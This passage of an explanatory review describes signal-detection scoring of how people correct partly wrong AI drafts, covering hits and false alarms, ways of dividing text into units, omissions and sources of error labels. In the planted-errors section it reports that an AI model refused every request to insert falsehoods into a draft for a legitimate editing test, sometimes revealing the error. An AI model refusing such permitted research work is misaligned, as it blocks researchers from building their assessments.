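# Signal-detection scoring of human corrections to AI drafts

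## Why a partly correct draft needs more than an accept-or-reject score

Signal-detection scoring of human corrections measures how well a person edits an AI draft that is partly right and partly wrong. The scorer divides the draft into units, which may be words, lines, spans of text, sentences, or claims (single statements that can be true or false on their own). For each unit, the scorer checks whether it was right in the draft and whether it is right in the version the person submits. Correcting an error counts in the person's favour. Leaving an error in place or making a correct passage wrong counts against them.

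The core of the method comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. Researchers in machine translation, grammar correction and program repair worked out how to line up a faulty text with its corrected version and judge each change. Few studies of people editing AI drafts have combined these methods yet, and most research on how people use AI output has measured something simpler.

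### One recommendation, taken or refused

In this research, reliance means what a person does with AI output, and trust is the attitude that may or may not lie behind it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies with objective measures of whether people relied on AI when they should. In 20 of them, participants answered a question alone, saw an AI system's recommendation, and then kept or changed their answer. The experimenter knows the right answer, so scoring is easy. Accepting wrong advice counts as over-reliance, and rejecting right advice counts as under-reliance. Thirteen of the studies reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance. The most common measure, used in 16 studies, was the accuracy of the final decision. Others counted how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, and about half used ratios that take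 the participant's first answer into account.

All of these measures treat each piece of advice as indivisible. For example, an AI system's recommendation to approve a loan is right or wrong as a whole, and a person can't accept only part of it.

Now suppose an AI system drafts a briefing note that makes 20 claims, 15 of them correct and 5 wrong. Editor A fixes three of the wrong claims and introduces an error into one of the correct ones. Editor B fixes four wrong claims and introduces errors into five correct ones. Neither makes any other changes. Each editor kept more than half of the claims and changed the rest, so "accepted" and "rejected" describe both editors equally badly. Neither option would have been right for this draft, because accepting it whole would pass on five errors and rejecting it whole would discard 15 correct claims.

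Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that reliance on language models is hard to measure because of the kind of output the models produce. Older measures were developed for systems that predict one label, and even the few studies of reliance on language models that the paper cites had participants judge single factual statements as true or false. One older measure, "weight of advice", does allow for degrees by recording how far a person moves a numerical estimate towards the AI's number, but it works only for numerical estimates. A user may believe one sentence of a paragraph and doubt the next, or accept its general direction and question a particular fact, so the unit of reliance can shift between word, sentence and topic within a single answer. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe a user who agrees with a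 model's argument for an option but does not follow the recommendation, and a yes-or-no measure cannot settle whether that user relied on the model.

Yes-or-no records are still used, sometimes for good reason. In *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) study how a company should choose which of its AI system's answers to send to a costly editor, who might be a human expert or a stronger AI system. They record 1 if the editor modifies an answer and 0 if the editor confirms it. Their two error rates measure how well the answers were chosen. One is the share of answers sent to the editor that needed no change, and the other is the share of skipped answers that the editor would have changed. One bit per answer is enough for that problem because they assume the editor returns a validated answer, so any modification marks a fault in the original. That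 assumption no longer holds when the editor is the person being tested. Editor A and Editor B would each score 1, and so would someone who corrected nothing and ruined one good sentence.

### How much of the text survives

An obvious fix is to replace the yes-or-no score with a measure of how much of the draft the user accepted or changed. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several such measures, including the number of words or suggestions a user adopts and the edit distance between the draft and the final text. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, and researchers usually divide it by the length of the text.

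Edit distance captures partial use of a draft, which accept-or-reject scoring cannot do, but it is a poor guide to whether the changes mattered. Changing a dose from 15 mg to 50 mg takes two character substitutions, and so does changing "grey" to "gray" twice. *MindCopilot* (2026), a work on how people write together with language models, includes a similar case in which correcting a temperature adds little to the distance, because character-level distance counts every substitution equally. Counting whole edit operations does not help much, since adding a missing constraint to an argument may take hard thinking but raises the count by only one.

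The share of a draft that a user keeps can also mislead about whose judgment prevailed. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied security analysts at a university who used an AI system to investigate alerts and draft the reports that close them. The researchers compared 108 drafts with the reports the analysts filed, using a similarity score that ignores word order. The median score was 96.7%, yet on 34 of the 108 tickets the analyst had struck out the action the AI recommended and filed the report with no action at all. Those tickets are real cases of the puzzle about the user who accepts the argument but refuses the advice. Their median score was 94.2%, only three percentage points below the 97.2% for tickets where the recommendation stood. Reports that analysts wrote from scratch still scored about 50%, because they described the same incident and named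 the same machines.

There is a deeper trouble with these figures. On ten of the 34 tickets the AI had judged the activity malicious. If it was right, the analysts deleted ten sound warnings, and if it was wrong they caught ten errors. The reuse score comes out the same either way, because nobody has told it which parts of the draft were correct. (The study was about adoption, and Banstola and colleagues say plainly that the analysts were not independent judges of the system's accuracy.)

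The 20-claim draft is a smaller example of the same problem. Editor A changed four of the 20 claims and kept the other 80%. An editor who replaced four correct claims with wrong ones would also have kept 80%, but would have ended up with nine wrong claims instead of A's three.

Scoring a partly correct draft therefore also requires a record of which units were right to begin with. Ibrahim and colleagues come close to this elsewhere in their proposal, where they list component-by-component acceptance of an output and controlled studies in which the experimenter deliberately plants errors. Combining these two ideas comes very close to unit-by-unit scoring, but it still needs a way to count the results.

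### Four outcomes

Signal detection theory took shape in the early 1950s, when statisticians and experimental psychologists were working on similar problems. David Green and John Swets's 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* became the standard treatment. In a typical experiment, a listener hears a burst of noise, sometimes with a faint tone mixed in, and says whether there was a tone. Detecting a tone is a hit, and failing to detect one is a miss. Reporting a tone when there was only noise is a false alarm, and correctly reporting no tone is a correct rejection. The researcher needs trials without a tone as much as trials with one, because a listener who always says "yes" will detect every tone.

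In editing, the error plays the part of the tone, and changing the text plays the part of saying "yes". Proofreading shows it at its simplest. *A dynamic backrest may help accommodate trunk movement* (2026), a comparison of office chairs, had participants correct misspelled text and sorted every word into one of the four outcomes according to whether the word was misspelled and whether the participant changed it. For an AI draft the scorer looks at how each unit ends up:

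| | Right in the final version | Wrong in the final version |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong in the draft** | Hit: the editor fixed an error | Miss: the error is still there, or another has replaced it |
| **Correct in the draft** | Correct rejection: the unit is still correct | False alarm: the editor made a correct unit wrong |

Removing a correct unit is also a false alarm if the removal does harm. Rewording a correct unit without making it incorrect is an unneeded edit, and authors disagree about whether that also counts as a false alarm.

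Two rates summarise the table. The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of wrong units in the draft. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of correct units. The different denominators matter because, in most drafts, an editor has many more chances to spoil a correct unit than to fix a wrong one.

Some authors who study AI advice reverse these labels, so it helps to check the definitions before reading their work. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting correct advice from an AI and a false alarm is accepting incorrect advice. An AI error that the human fails to catch is therefore a false alarm in that scheme and a miss in this one.

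Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, made the case for bringing signal detection to the human supervision of AI. Laws and ethical guidelines increasingly call for effective oversight of AI in high-risk settings, and they argue that such oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors. They then separate two things that a plain count of caught errors runs together. One is sensitivity, how well people are able to detect errors. The other is response bias, their tendency to report an error given a certain amount of perceived evidence for one. Two supervisors may be equally good at telling good output from bad and still behave quite differently, because one speaks up at the first doubt and the other waits to be sure. (Statisticians calculate the pair from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, as d′ and the criterion, c.)

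Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones, and they accept that someone must therefore choose a standard of fairness before hits can be defined. Their paper argues for a framework and reports no experiment. It also concerns detection, while an editor has to correct errors as well as detect them. A supervisor succeeds by reporting that a date looks wrong, but an editor who replaces it with another wrong date leaves a false claim in the text, which the table above counts as a miss.

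### The two editors scored

With the four outcomes in hand, the difference between Editor A and Editor B is easy to state.

| | Editor A | Editor B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 5 wrong claims) | 3 | 4 |
| Misses | 2 | 1 |
| False alarms (of 15 correct claims) | 1 | 5 |
| Correct rejections | 14 | 10 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 7% | 33% |
| Wrong claims in the final version | 3 | 6 |

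B caught more errors than A but handed in six wrong claims, one more than the untouched draft contained, so the organisation would have done better to send the AI's version unchanged. A cut the total to three. Anyone who hired on hits alone would still choose B, which is why Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, warn that a test scored that way "rewards suspicion".

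B's hit rate of 80% and false-alarm rate of 33% make this draft worse, because B changes four of the five wrong claims but also five of the fifteen correct ones. With three correct claims for every wrong one, an editor's hit rate must be more than three times the false-alarm rate to improve the draft. A's is nine times as high, and B's is 2.4 times. The required ratio rises as AI drafts get better, so a heavy-handed editor who was useful with last year's system may make this year's drafts worse.

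A count of the errors left at the end can't replace the table, because it doesn't show whether an editor missed those errors or introduced them. The count would correctly rank A above B, but it would tie A with an editor who fixed two wrong claims and changed nothing else. Both would finish with three errors, although A missed fewer and made some correct claims wrong. That difference matters for training editors or redesigning the screen they work on.

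### What a miss or a false alarm says about reliance

In the older vocabulary, a miss is normally over-reliance, because the person kept AI content that was wrong. A false alarm is normally under-reliance, because the person discarded or spoiled AI content that was right. One editor can do both in the same document, as A and B each did, and a single verdict on the whole draft cannot record that. The botched repair is an exception, because an editor who replaces one wrong date with another has not relied on the AI's date.

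Signal-detection scoring records what an editor did, but not why. A miss could mean that the editor never checked for the error, or that they checked but didn't know enough to recognise it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes code by itself. Some of the agent's code passed the automatic checks on screen but still contained a defect. Of 71 such silent defects, 43 went unresolved. Some participants had run only generic checks, or had never produced the evidence that would expose the fault. Others had evidence of the defect and misread it. A table of outcomes would count all of these cases as misses, though the first group may need a push to test harder and the second may need to know more about the code. Asking the participants would not have separated the two groups either,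 because in 34 of the 43 cases they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

False alarms have mixed causes too. An editor may distrust a correct claim and replace it, or may believe it and damage it while tidying the prose. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), a study of beginners revising AI-written video descriptions for blind audiences, found both errors that survived revision and edits that introduced new problems. In one cooking video, the draft mentioned golden fritters "with chili sauce", and a participant smoothing the sentence wrote that they "can be served with ketchup". The video shows a red sauce but never identifies it. The participant was trying to improve the description and seems not to have disagreed with the AI. The edit may not even have been a false alarm, because the draft's chili sauce had no better support than the ketchup, and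 a strict judge would have marked that claim wrong before the edit.

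## Dividing a draft into units

A scorer could treat the cooking-video description as one unit, or treat the mention of chili sauce as a separate claim. The scorer makes this choice before labelling or counting anything, and it can change whether an edit scores well or badly.

Suppose an AI system writes this sentence in a summary of a medical study: "The trial enrolled 412 patients in 2019 and found no effect." Only the 412 is wrong. The editor corrects it but also wrongly changes 2019 to 2018.

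| Unit | In the draft | Outcome | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 1 wrong | 1 miss | 0 of 1 | None (no correct units) |
| Claim | 1 wrong, 2 correct | 1 hit, 1 false alarm, 1 correct rejection | 1 of 1 | 1 in 2 |
| Word | 1 wrong, 10 correct | 1 hit, 1 false alarm, 9 correct rejections | 1 of 1 | 1 in 10 |

If the whole sentence is the unit, the editor scores the same as someone who made no changes, because the sentence was wrong before the edit and is still wrong after it. Dividing it into three claims (the trial enrolled 412 patients, it enrolled them in 2019, it found no effect) shows that the editor fixed one error but introduced another in the date. Dividing it into words also shows both changes, but the nine correct rejections then include words like "the" and "in", which the editor was unlikely to get wrong, and this makes the editor seem less prone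 to introducing errors.

### Two conditions for a good unit

Program repair has the clearest definitions of a unit. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) tests how precisely AI models fix faulty code. It plants bugs in working programs and requires the bugs to be atomic and independent.

A bug is atomic if a smallest possible correction sits on one unbroken run of lines. To prevent a partial fix from earning full credit, the benchmark also tests bugs longer than one line by undoing each possible part of the damage and rerunning the program's tests. It keeps the bug only if every partial repair still fails. A four-line bug has 14 partial repairs, but a 30-line bug has more than a billion, so the benchmark tries only single-line repairs for its longest bugs, and their atomicity is not certain.

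Prose needs a stricter version of this condition. A prose unit should contain nothing that an editor could usefully fix, or spoil, separately from the rest. Two separate errors side by side would pass the benchmark's check, because the program still fails if only one is fixed. But an editor who fixes one of two wrong facts in a sentence has helped the reader, and scoring the whole sentence as a miss ignores that improvement.

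Two bugs are independent if fixing one doesn't change the work needed to fix the other. The formal test is to plant both bugs in the same program and check whether its smallest corrections are those for the first bug combined with those for the second. In practice, the benchmark keeps planted bugs a few lines apart, and by its own count bugs still interacted in 1.65% of cases.

Distance between units does much less to keep them independent in prose. Suppose the trial summary continues, "It closed a year later", and the trial did close in 2020. If the editor changes 2019 to 2018 in the first sentence, the unedited second sentence becomes false. Similarly, changing a total on the first page can make a percentage on the twelfth page wrong. A scorer can't remove these links from a real draft, but can note them in advance and decide whether one bad change should count as one false alarm or two.

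### Words and lines

Words are the easiest units to extract. Software splits the draft at spaces and punctuation, and anyone who runs it gets the same list. Researchers who study machine translation quality have used words as units for years, and *Quality Estimation without Human-labeled Data* (2021) describes the usual method. A translator corrects the machine's output by hand, which is called post-editing. A program then matches the two versions using as few changes as possible and tags each word of the machine translation OK if the translator kept it or BAD if the translator deleted or replaced it.

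The rule is mechanical enough for others to reproduce. *IndicQE-APE* (2026), a collection of translation data for Indian languages, re-derived a set of published tags from the translations and post-edits alone. The new tags correlated at 0.963 with the originals over 633,988 words and punctuation marks. But tags made this way can't be used to grade the translator whose edits produced them, since every deletion or replacement counts as fixing an error by definition. Someone scoring editors can use the same division into words but needs labels from another source.

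Words work well as units when an error is confined to one place, such as a misspelling or a wrong name or dose. They work badly when the error is in the statement as a whole. If a draft reads "the drug reduced deaths" and deaths fell equally in the untreated group, it is hard to say which of the four words is wrong. Rewording is also a problem, because an editor can replace most of the words in a sentence without changing its meaning.

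Code is usually divided into lines or into tokens, the individual names and symbols on a line. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for lines in *QiMeng-PRepair*, where they train AI models to repair programs without rewriting them. Changing `a = b` to `a = c` alters one token in three but changes what the whole assignment does, so counting tokens understates the change, while counting lines records one full line. They also point out that programmers review code by line, using tools such as git diff that display changes that way.

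Ke and colleagues then checked whether the choice of unit affected their results. They scored eight methods of repairing Verilog, a language for describing hardware, by line and by token, and they report that the ranking is "fully consistent". That is true when a repair may use at most 1 or 1.5 times the necessary edits. When it may use twice as many, switching from line to token scoring moves a model trained only to produce working code from seventh place to fifth and raises its score from 23.85% to 38.42%. This model rewrites heavily, and it probably scores better by token because a rewritten line keeps many of its old tokens. The best method stays far ahead under both units, so the main result holds, but the unit clearly matters when comparing methods that edit lightly with methods that edit heavily.

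Lines also need some preparation, because models often add comments or change the layout. Ke and colleagues remove these comments and layout changes before measuring. Even then, a line can contain two faults or only part of one. In ordinary prose, line breaks depend on the width of the page, so lines are of little use as units outside code and perhaps poetry.

### Marked spans

Human annotators can highlight the errors in a draft instead of dividing it mechanically. Zerva, Blain and colleagues (2022) describe the scheme that translation researchers use in *Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*. An expert marks each faulty stretch of text, gives it a type such as mistranslation or style, and rates it minor, major or critical. A marked stretch can begin and end at any character. The scoring formula in *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* (2023) assigns 1 penalty point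 to a minor error, 5 to a major one and 10 to a critical one, then divides the total by the length of the translation.

Spans suit errors that spread over a phrase, and the ratings let a scorer treat a wrong dose as worse than clumsy wording. Their weakness for signal-detection scoring is that annotators mark only the errors. They leave the correct text undivided, so a scorer has no correct units to count and cannot calculate a false-alarm rate.

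The usual remedy is to turn the spans into word tags, and *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT19 Translation Quality Estimation Shared Task* (2019) lists what this loses. The severity ratings disappear, because every marked word becomes BAD. A span that covers only part of a word gets the whole word tagged BAD. Turning the tags back into spans requires joining neighbouring BAD words, which can merge two errors into one.

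People also disagree about where a span starts and stops. In *ClaimPT* (2026), annotators marked claims in Portuguese news articles, and two spans counted as the same if their borders were within four characters of each other. Even so, agreement was only 0.50 on the F1 scale, where 1 means full agreement. Part of the shortfall came from articles that only one of the two annotators had marked. These annotators marked claims, not errors, but a scorer who uses error spans should expect similar trouble and have at least two people mark the same drafts.

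### Sentences

Sentences avoid both problems. Software finds them with few mistakes, every word of the draft belongs to exactly one, and each keeps its own context. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) argue for using sentences in automatic fact-checking because a sentence worth checking can often stand alone, and breaking it up introduces errors, either by splitting it too far or by changing its meaning.

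Their system still checks some sentences in parts. It maps the stated connections between the people, things and dates in a sentence. If the map falls into separate pieces, or if the chain of connections across it is long, the system checks the parts one by one. Otherwise it checks the sentence whole. One false part makes the entire sentence false. This rule is sensible for fact-checking, but when used to score an editor it produces the miss in the trial example, where an editor who fixes one error and introduces another in the same sentence appears to have done nothing.

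Whole sentences work well as units in drafts where each sentence contains one statement, such as a list of findings. A scorer could also use Wang and colleagues' compromise and split only the sentences that contain several separate statements.

### Splitting prose into claims

According to Wang and colleagues, FActScore (Min et al., 2023) was the first method to fact-check long texts by atomic claims. An AI model breaks the text into short statements, a checker compares each one with a source of evidence, and the score is the share of statements that the evidence supports. Most later systems work the same way but split the text more carefully.

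Claimify is a good example of such a method. Metropolitansky and Larson developed it at Microsoft Research and described it in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025). Suppose the second sentence of the trial summary reads, "Disappointingly, it closed a year later." Claimify would handle it roughly as follows.

1. Ordinary software splits the text into sentences, and a language model reads each one along with its neighbours.
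2. The model drops what nobody can check. "Disappointingly" is an opinion, so it goes, and the rest of the sentence stays.
3. The model looks for ambiguity. "It" could in principle mean several things, but the previous sentence makes clear that it means the trial. If the context did not settle the question, Claimify would set the whole sentence aside, even if parts of it were clear.
4. The model writes out the claims, with missing context restored in brackets: "[The trial] closed a year [after it enrolled its patients]."

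*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) adds a step before the final split. The model first identifies relations in the sentence, such as who said something, what caused what, and what is negated. Without that step, "critics say the trial was too small" can turn into the claim that the trial was too small, which may be false even if the original sentence is true.

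Restoring context takes judgment. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, John Smith, a guest on a podcast about electric vehicles, argues for government regulation. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a checker who finds Smith opposing regulation in health care might mark it false even though the original sentence was accurate. Metropolitansky and Larson propose treating missing context as a fault only if adding it would change the verdict.

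Too much context is also a risk when the claims are used to score an editor. Suppose the splitter adds one year to the draft's 2019 and writes "the trial closed in 2020". If 2019 is wrong, one mistake becomes two wrong units. The wording in step 4 avoids this.

A splitter built for fact-checking discards advice because advice is neither true nor false. In Banstola and colleagues' study of security analysts, the analysts overruled the recommended action more visibly than any other part of the draft, and a list of factual claims would leave it out. If advice matters in a draft, the scorer has to add it to the list by hand and decide what counts as good advice.

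### How far the splitter changes the result

A text does not determine how finely it should be split. Metropolitansky and Larson note that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be divided into a claim about each state, and then further, down to "California exists". They conclude that the pursuit of ever smaller claims "lacks a clear endpoint". For scoring editors, the stricter version of atomicity provides a workable endpoint. Splitting stops when no part of a claim could be fixed or spoiled separately, which rules out "California exists" because no editor would change that claim on its own.

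Existing splitters produce very different numbers of claims from the same text. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four of them on the same collection of chatbot answers, using the same language model. Their test of whether the claims followed from the text included 7,420 claims from VeriScore, 12,406 from Claimify and 27,717 from DnD. VeriScore's claims covered only 56% of the checkable details in the answers, while about one in nine of DnD's claims did not follow from the text. Claimify's claims covered 88% of the details, and 99% of its claims followed from the text.

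If most of the extra claims are correct and trivial, the same edits could give an editor a false-alarm rate several times lower on the longer list than on the shorter one. Extra claims can also repeat each other. Magomere and colleagues had people rate the output of several splitters, and the claims from FActScore's method were complete but overlapped heavily and included trivia, such as the statement that a certain date is a date. Overlapping claims are not independent. If one wrong number appears in three claims, correcting it counts as three hits.

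Finer splitting does not make fact-checking more accurate either. In the cleanest comparison that Magomere and colleagues report, the same language model split the same individual sentences under two sets of instructions, and the same AI checker judged the results. FActScore's instructions produced 10.76 claims per sentence and VeriScore's produced 2.49. The checker scored 65.7 out of 100 on the longer lists and 71.6 on the shorter ones.

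Splitting too little is also harmful, because a false detail is easy to overlook when it shares a unit with many true ones. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) presents a system that uses the checker's confidence to learn when to split. In the tests by Magomere and colleagues, it averaged only 1.66 claims per text. On long chatbot answers, the checker that used those claims recognised 94% of the sound answers but only 8% of the unsound ones.

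Good splitters rarely misstate the text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted and found that one misrepresented its source and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. People can also agree fairly well on lists of claims. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), annotators agreed on the number of claims in a sentence in 93% of the cases they shared. *VISTA* (2025) reports an average F1 of 0.86 between annotators' lists of claims from chatbot conversations, but those annotators were revising lists that a program had generated, which probably made them agree more than if they had written the lists themselves.

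How finely a draft is divided is a bigger worry than plain mistakes. It is safest to settle the list of units before looking at any edits, check it by hand for overlaps and trivia, and use the same list for every editor who receives that draft. Rates from two studies that used different splitters are not comparable, even if the units are called "claims" in both.

### Content that is missing from the draft

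All of these methods divide only the text already in the draft. If the trial summary leaves out that a third of the patients dropped out, each of its claims may still be correct, and an editor who adds the missing fact gets no credit because no unit was wrong. The scorer has to create units for omissions, either as gaps between words or from a list of what the draft should contain.

Tagging gaps comes from translation research. *"Bilingual Expert" Can Find Translation Errors* (2018) describes putting a tag before the first word, after the last, and between each pair of adjacent words, so a translation of 11 words has 12 gaps. A gap is BAD if a word should go there. *OpenKiwi* (2019), a software package for estimating translation quality, also tags the words of the original text that the translator left out or got wrong. In scoring an editor, a scorer can also use gaps to record false material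 that the editor inserts. But gaps enlarge the denominator again. With 12 correct gaps added, the spoiled year in the trial sentence becomes 1 false alarm in 22 correct units.

In 2022 the annual translation competition that Zerva and colleagues organised dropped gap tags. Instead, it marked the word to the right of an omission as BAD and added an artificial final word to each sentence to catch omissions at the end. This keeps the list short, but the word marked BAD may itself be correct. If an editor inserts the missing text and leaves that word unchanged, a scorer who looks only at the tagged word would record a miss.

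Omissions can also go unrecorded without anyone noticing. According to WMT, the conference that hosts the competition, its English–German and Chinese–English training sets had no information about missing words, so omissions there have no BAD tag.

Gaps work as units in translation because the original shows what is missing and roughly where it belongs. A missing caveat in a report could go in many places, so it is more practical for the scorer to list the required content, using the source documents or the task instructions. Each required item missing from the draft counts as a wrong unit, scored as a hit if the editor supplies it correctly and a miss otherwise.

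Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, shows how much it matters which text the list of units comes from. Three AI models judged whether answers were complete, some of which had only half the content of a reference answer. When the models split the answer into claims and checked each one, they recognised 55.5%, 16% and 12.5% of the half-answers as incomplete. When they split the reference instead and looked for each item in the answer, the figures rose to 95%, 87% and 74.5%.

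The test favoured the second method because it looks for missing items, and Zhang made the half-answers by cutting the list of correct answers in two. A strict list can also require more than a reader needs, and Zhang's hand labels for 60 cases were more lenient than the automatic ones. But the basic reason for the difference also applies to scoring editors, since a list made from the draft has no entry for anything the draft leaves out.

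AI reviewers have particular trouble with omissions when they see only the finished text. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 published psychology papers. Some were altered statements and others were deletions, such as removing a sentence that explained how the researchers calculated their main measure. Litvak gave the papers to leading AI models and two commercial reviewing tools between March and June 2026. The best system caught 71 of the errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions.

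One of the seven was a passage stating that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported every measure and excluded participant. Without it, a careful reviewer would ask whether they had tried several analyses and published the one that worked, but none of the AI systems flagged this problem.

An AI model classified each review comment as matching a planted error or not, and Litvak spot-checked the classifications. The study did not measure false alarms, which matters because the systems that caught more errors generally made more comments. It tested AI systems finding errors, not people correcting them, so it gives no estimate of how often a human editor would notice a deletion. It does give scorers a practical way to include omissions in a test of human editors, because someone who deletes a passage on purpose knows what is missing and can add it to the list before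 editing starts.

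## Deciding which units are wrong

Someone who deliberately deletes a passage from a draft knows one error in it. To score an editor, the scorer also needs to decide which of the other units are wrong before looking at any edits. Otherwise the edits will influence the labels, because a confident correction makes the original look wrong.

### Why the editor's final version can't be the standard

The easiest way to label a draft is to treat everything the editor changed as wrong. Translation researchers do this to tag words as OK or BAD. *MLQE-PE* (2020), a collection of machine translations and their hand-corrected versions, uses these tags to record how much work the correction took. The translator's own decisions are the right basis for that measure.

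Labels taken from an editor's own changes are useless for testing that editor, because they count every edit as a hit and make misses and false alarms impossible. Scored this way, the editor who corrected the 412 in the trial summary but made the correct year wrong gets two hits out of two and no false alarms. An editor who replaced two correct words with nonsense would get the same perfect score.

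Real editors make both kinds of mistake. *Correct Me If You Can* (2020) examined hand-corrected machine translations and found that editors had changed some that were already adequate and fluent. In another case, the machine had altered the name of a piece of software and the editors did not correct it. Labels taken from the final versions would mark the adequate translations as faulty and the wrong name as correct.

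The labels therefore have to come from somewhere else. There are four main sources.

| Source of labels | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Inventing believable errors | Errors the AI made by itself |
| Expert checking against source documents | Hours of skilled reading for each draft | Errors the sources don't settle |
| Automatic tests, for code | Writing the tests | Faults that no test triggers |
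| Agreement among independent editors | Several complete edits of each draft | Errors that most editors overlook |

### Planted errors

Planting errors gives the most certain labels, because whoever plants an error knows where it is and what it replaced. Getting an AI model to plant errors in its own draft can be difficult. Peh and colleagues are developing a test in which job candidates check an AI's draft. When they told the model to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials, it refused all five times and sometimes explained why, which would have revealed the planted error. They now let the model reply normally and use a program to insert the errors afterwards. The errors are unsupported additions and omissions, which earlier studies found to be common in machine-written summaries. Peh and colleagues also put true but surprising statements beside the errors, so a candidate who changes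 everything that looks odd will produce false alarms.

In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 serious errors by hand in machine translations that professional translators were going to correct. One error removed a negation, so a medical abstract reported significant differences where the original reported none. Another replaced the name of one enzyme with that of a different enzyme. They made the same errors in the Italian and Dutch versions so they could compare the two groups of translators.

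The score can depend on who writes the errors. In an early trial for the *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, the researchers made bugs through simple mechanical changes, such as turning "less than" into "less than or equal to". Leading AI models scored at least 90% on these, so the researchers had AI models write subtler bugs. The models under test fixed 83.1% of the bugs written by GPT-5.1-Codex and 67.6% of those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human editors would probably show a similar difference, so hit rates from two sets of planted errors are hard to compare.

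Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. The benchmark's researchers asked experienced programmers to tell its bugs from those in another collection, and the programmers were right 55% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. The researchers conclude that their bugs pass for natural ones, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the other collection as "synthetic", so the result is weak evidence for that conclusion.

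Scorers must also decide whether editors may use AI while they check. When Peh and colleagues gave their model a faulty draft along with its source, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. An editor who pastes both into a chatbot may therefore get a perfect hit rate without reading them.

### Checking against source documents

To find the errors an AI made by itself, someone has to compare the draft with its sources. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) describes a procedure for AI responses that are supposed to rely on a supplied text. Annotators marked the smallest spans that would have to change for the response to agree with the text. After a pilot with 17 annotators, the researchers looked for common mistakes and disagreements and revised the instructions. Three annotators then marked every response, and a word or part of a word counted as wrong if at least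 two of them had marked it.

Despite this care, the annotators agreed only moderately on whether a response contained any error. Their Fleiss' kappa was between 0.39 and 0.55, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means full agreement.

Annotators also find it hard to mark only the smallest span. According to *Enoki* (2026), they frequently include correct words along with the false content. Suppose an annotator marks "412 patients in 2019" in the trial summary when only the number is wrong. If the scorer counts words, an editor who corrects the number and rightly leaves the rest gets one hit and three misses. The problem mostly disappears if the annotator gives a verdict on each claim in a list, because the list already sets the boundaries.

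### Automatic tests for code

Programs are easier to check because a computer can run them. The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* keeps a planted bug only if the program then fails its tests, so harmless changes aren't labelled as errors. The tests can also be used to check the repaired program, and any repair that works will pass, even if it differs from the one the researchers expected.

Tests can't find faults in code they never run, so the benchmark includes an optional check that prevents bugs from being planted in such lines. Some wrong repairs still pass. To estimate how many, the researchers submitted 216 AI repairs to LeetCode, a programming site with its own hidden tests. These repairs had all passed the benchmark's tests but differed from the reference solution. LeetCode rejected four, or 1.85%. With so few rejections, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 4.7%. Experts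 who read a separate sample of 100 passing repairs found no wrong ones.

The four rejected repairs had an average edit precision of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the accepted ones, so a larger share of their changes was unnecessary. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but it would make sense for weak tests to favour editors who rewrite heavily. The researchers suggest that the error rate is low because a repair starts from a nearly correct program. They cite an error rate of 6.5% for programs written from scratch and checked with tests from one of the same collections. If an editor replaces whole sections of a program, the scorer should probably expect a rate closer to 6.5%.

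### Agreement among independent editors

When no test can be run and no source settles every question, other editors can supply the labels. Sarti and colleagues had three professional translators for each language correct the machine translations before the main study. A span counted as a minor error if two of the three changed it, and as a major error if all three did. These translators took no further part in the study, which matters because an editor who helps set the standard has an advantage when scored against it.

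Sarti and colleagues reasoned that more people are likely to notice a serious error than a small one. That is plausible, but the number of people who change something also depends on how easy it is to notice. All three translators could miss a wrong dose that looks ordinary but change a phrase that is merely clumsy.

Later translators who worked on the same texts without seeing these labels changed only 18% of the marked characters in Italian and 28% in Dutch. Part of the gap arises because changing a word's ending leaves most of its characters alone. The rest could be errors that the later translators missed or matters of taste on which the first three happened to agree, and agreement alone can't show which.

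Six more translators per language also marked errors in 148 passages, both in the machine translation and in every edited version. With the planted errors, the study had three sources of labels for the same texts, so a scorer could check each against the others.

### Natural errors in a draft with planted ones

An AI draft with planted errors may also contain errors the AI made itself. A scorer who treats everything except the planted errors as correct may penalise an editor for fixing one of the AI's own errors.

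Suppose a draft has 20 claims. The scorer planted errors in five, and two of the other 15 were already wrong. Editor C fixes all seven errors, and Editor D fixes only the five planted ones. Neither makes any other changes. If the scorer uses the AI's original draft as the answer key, the editors score as follows:

| | Editor C | Editor D |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, planted labels only | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
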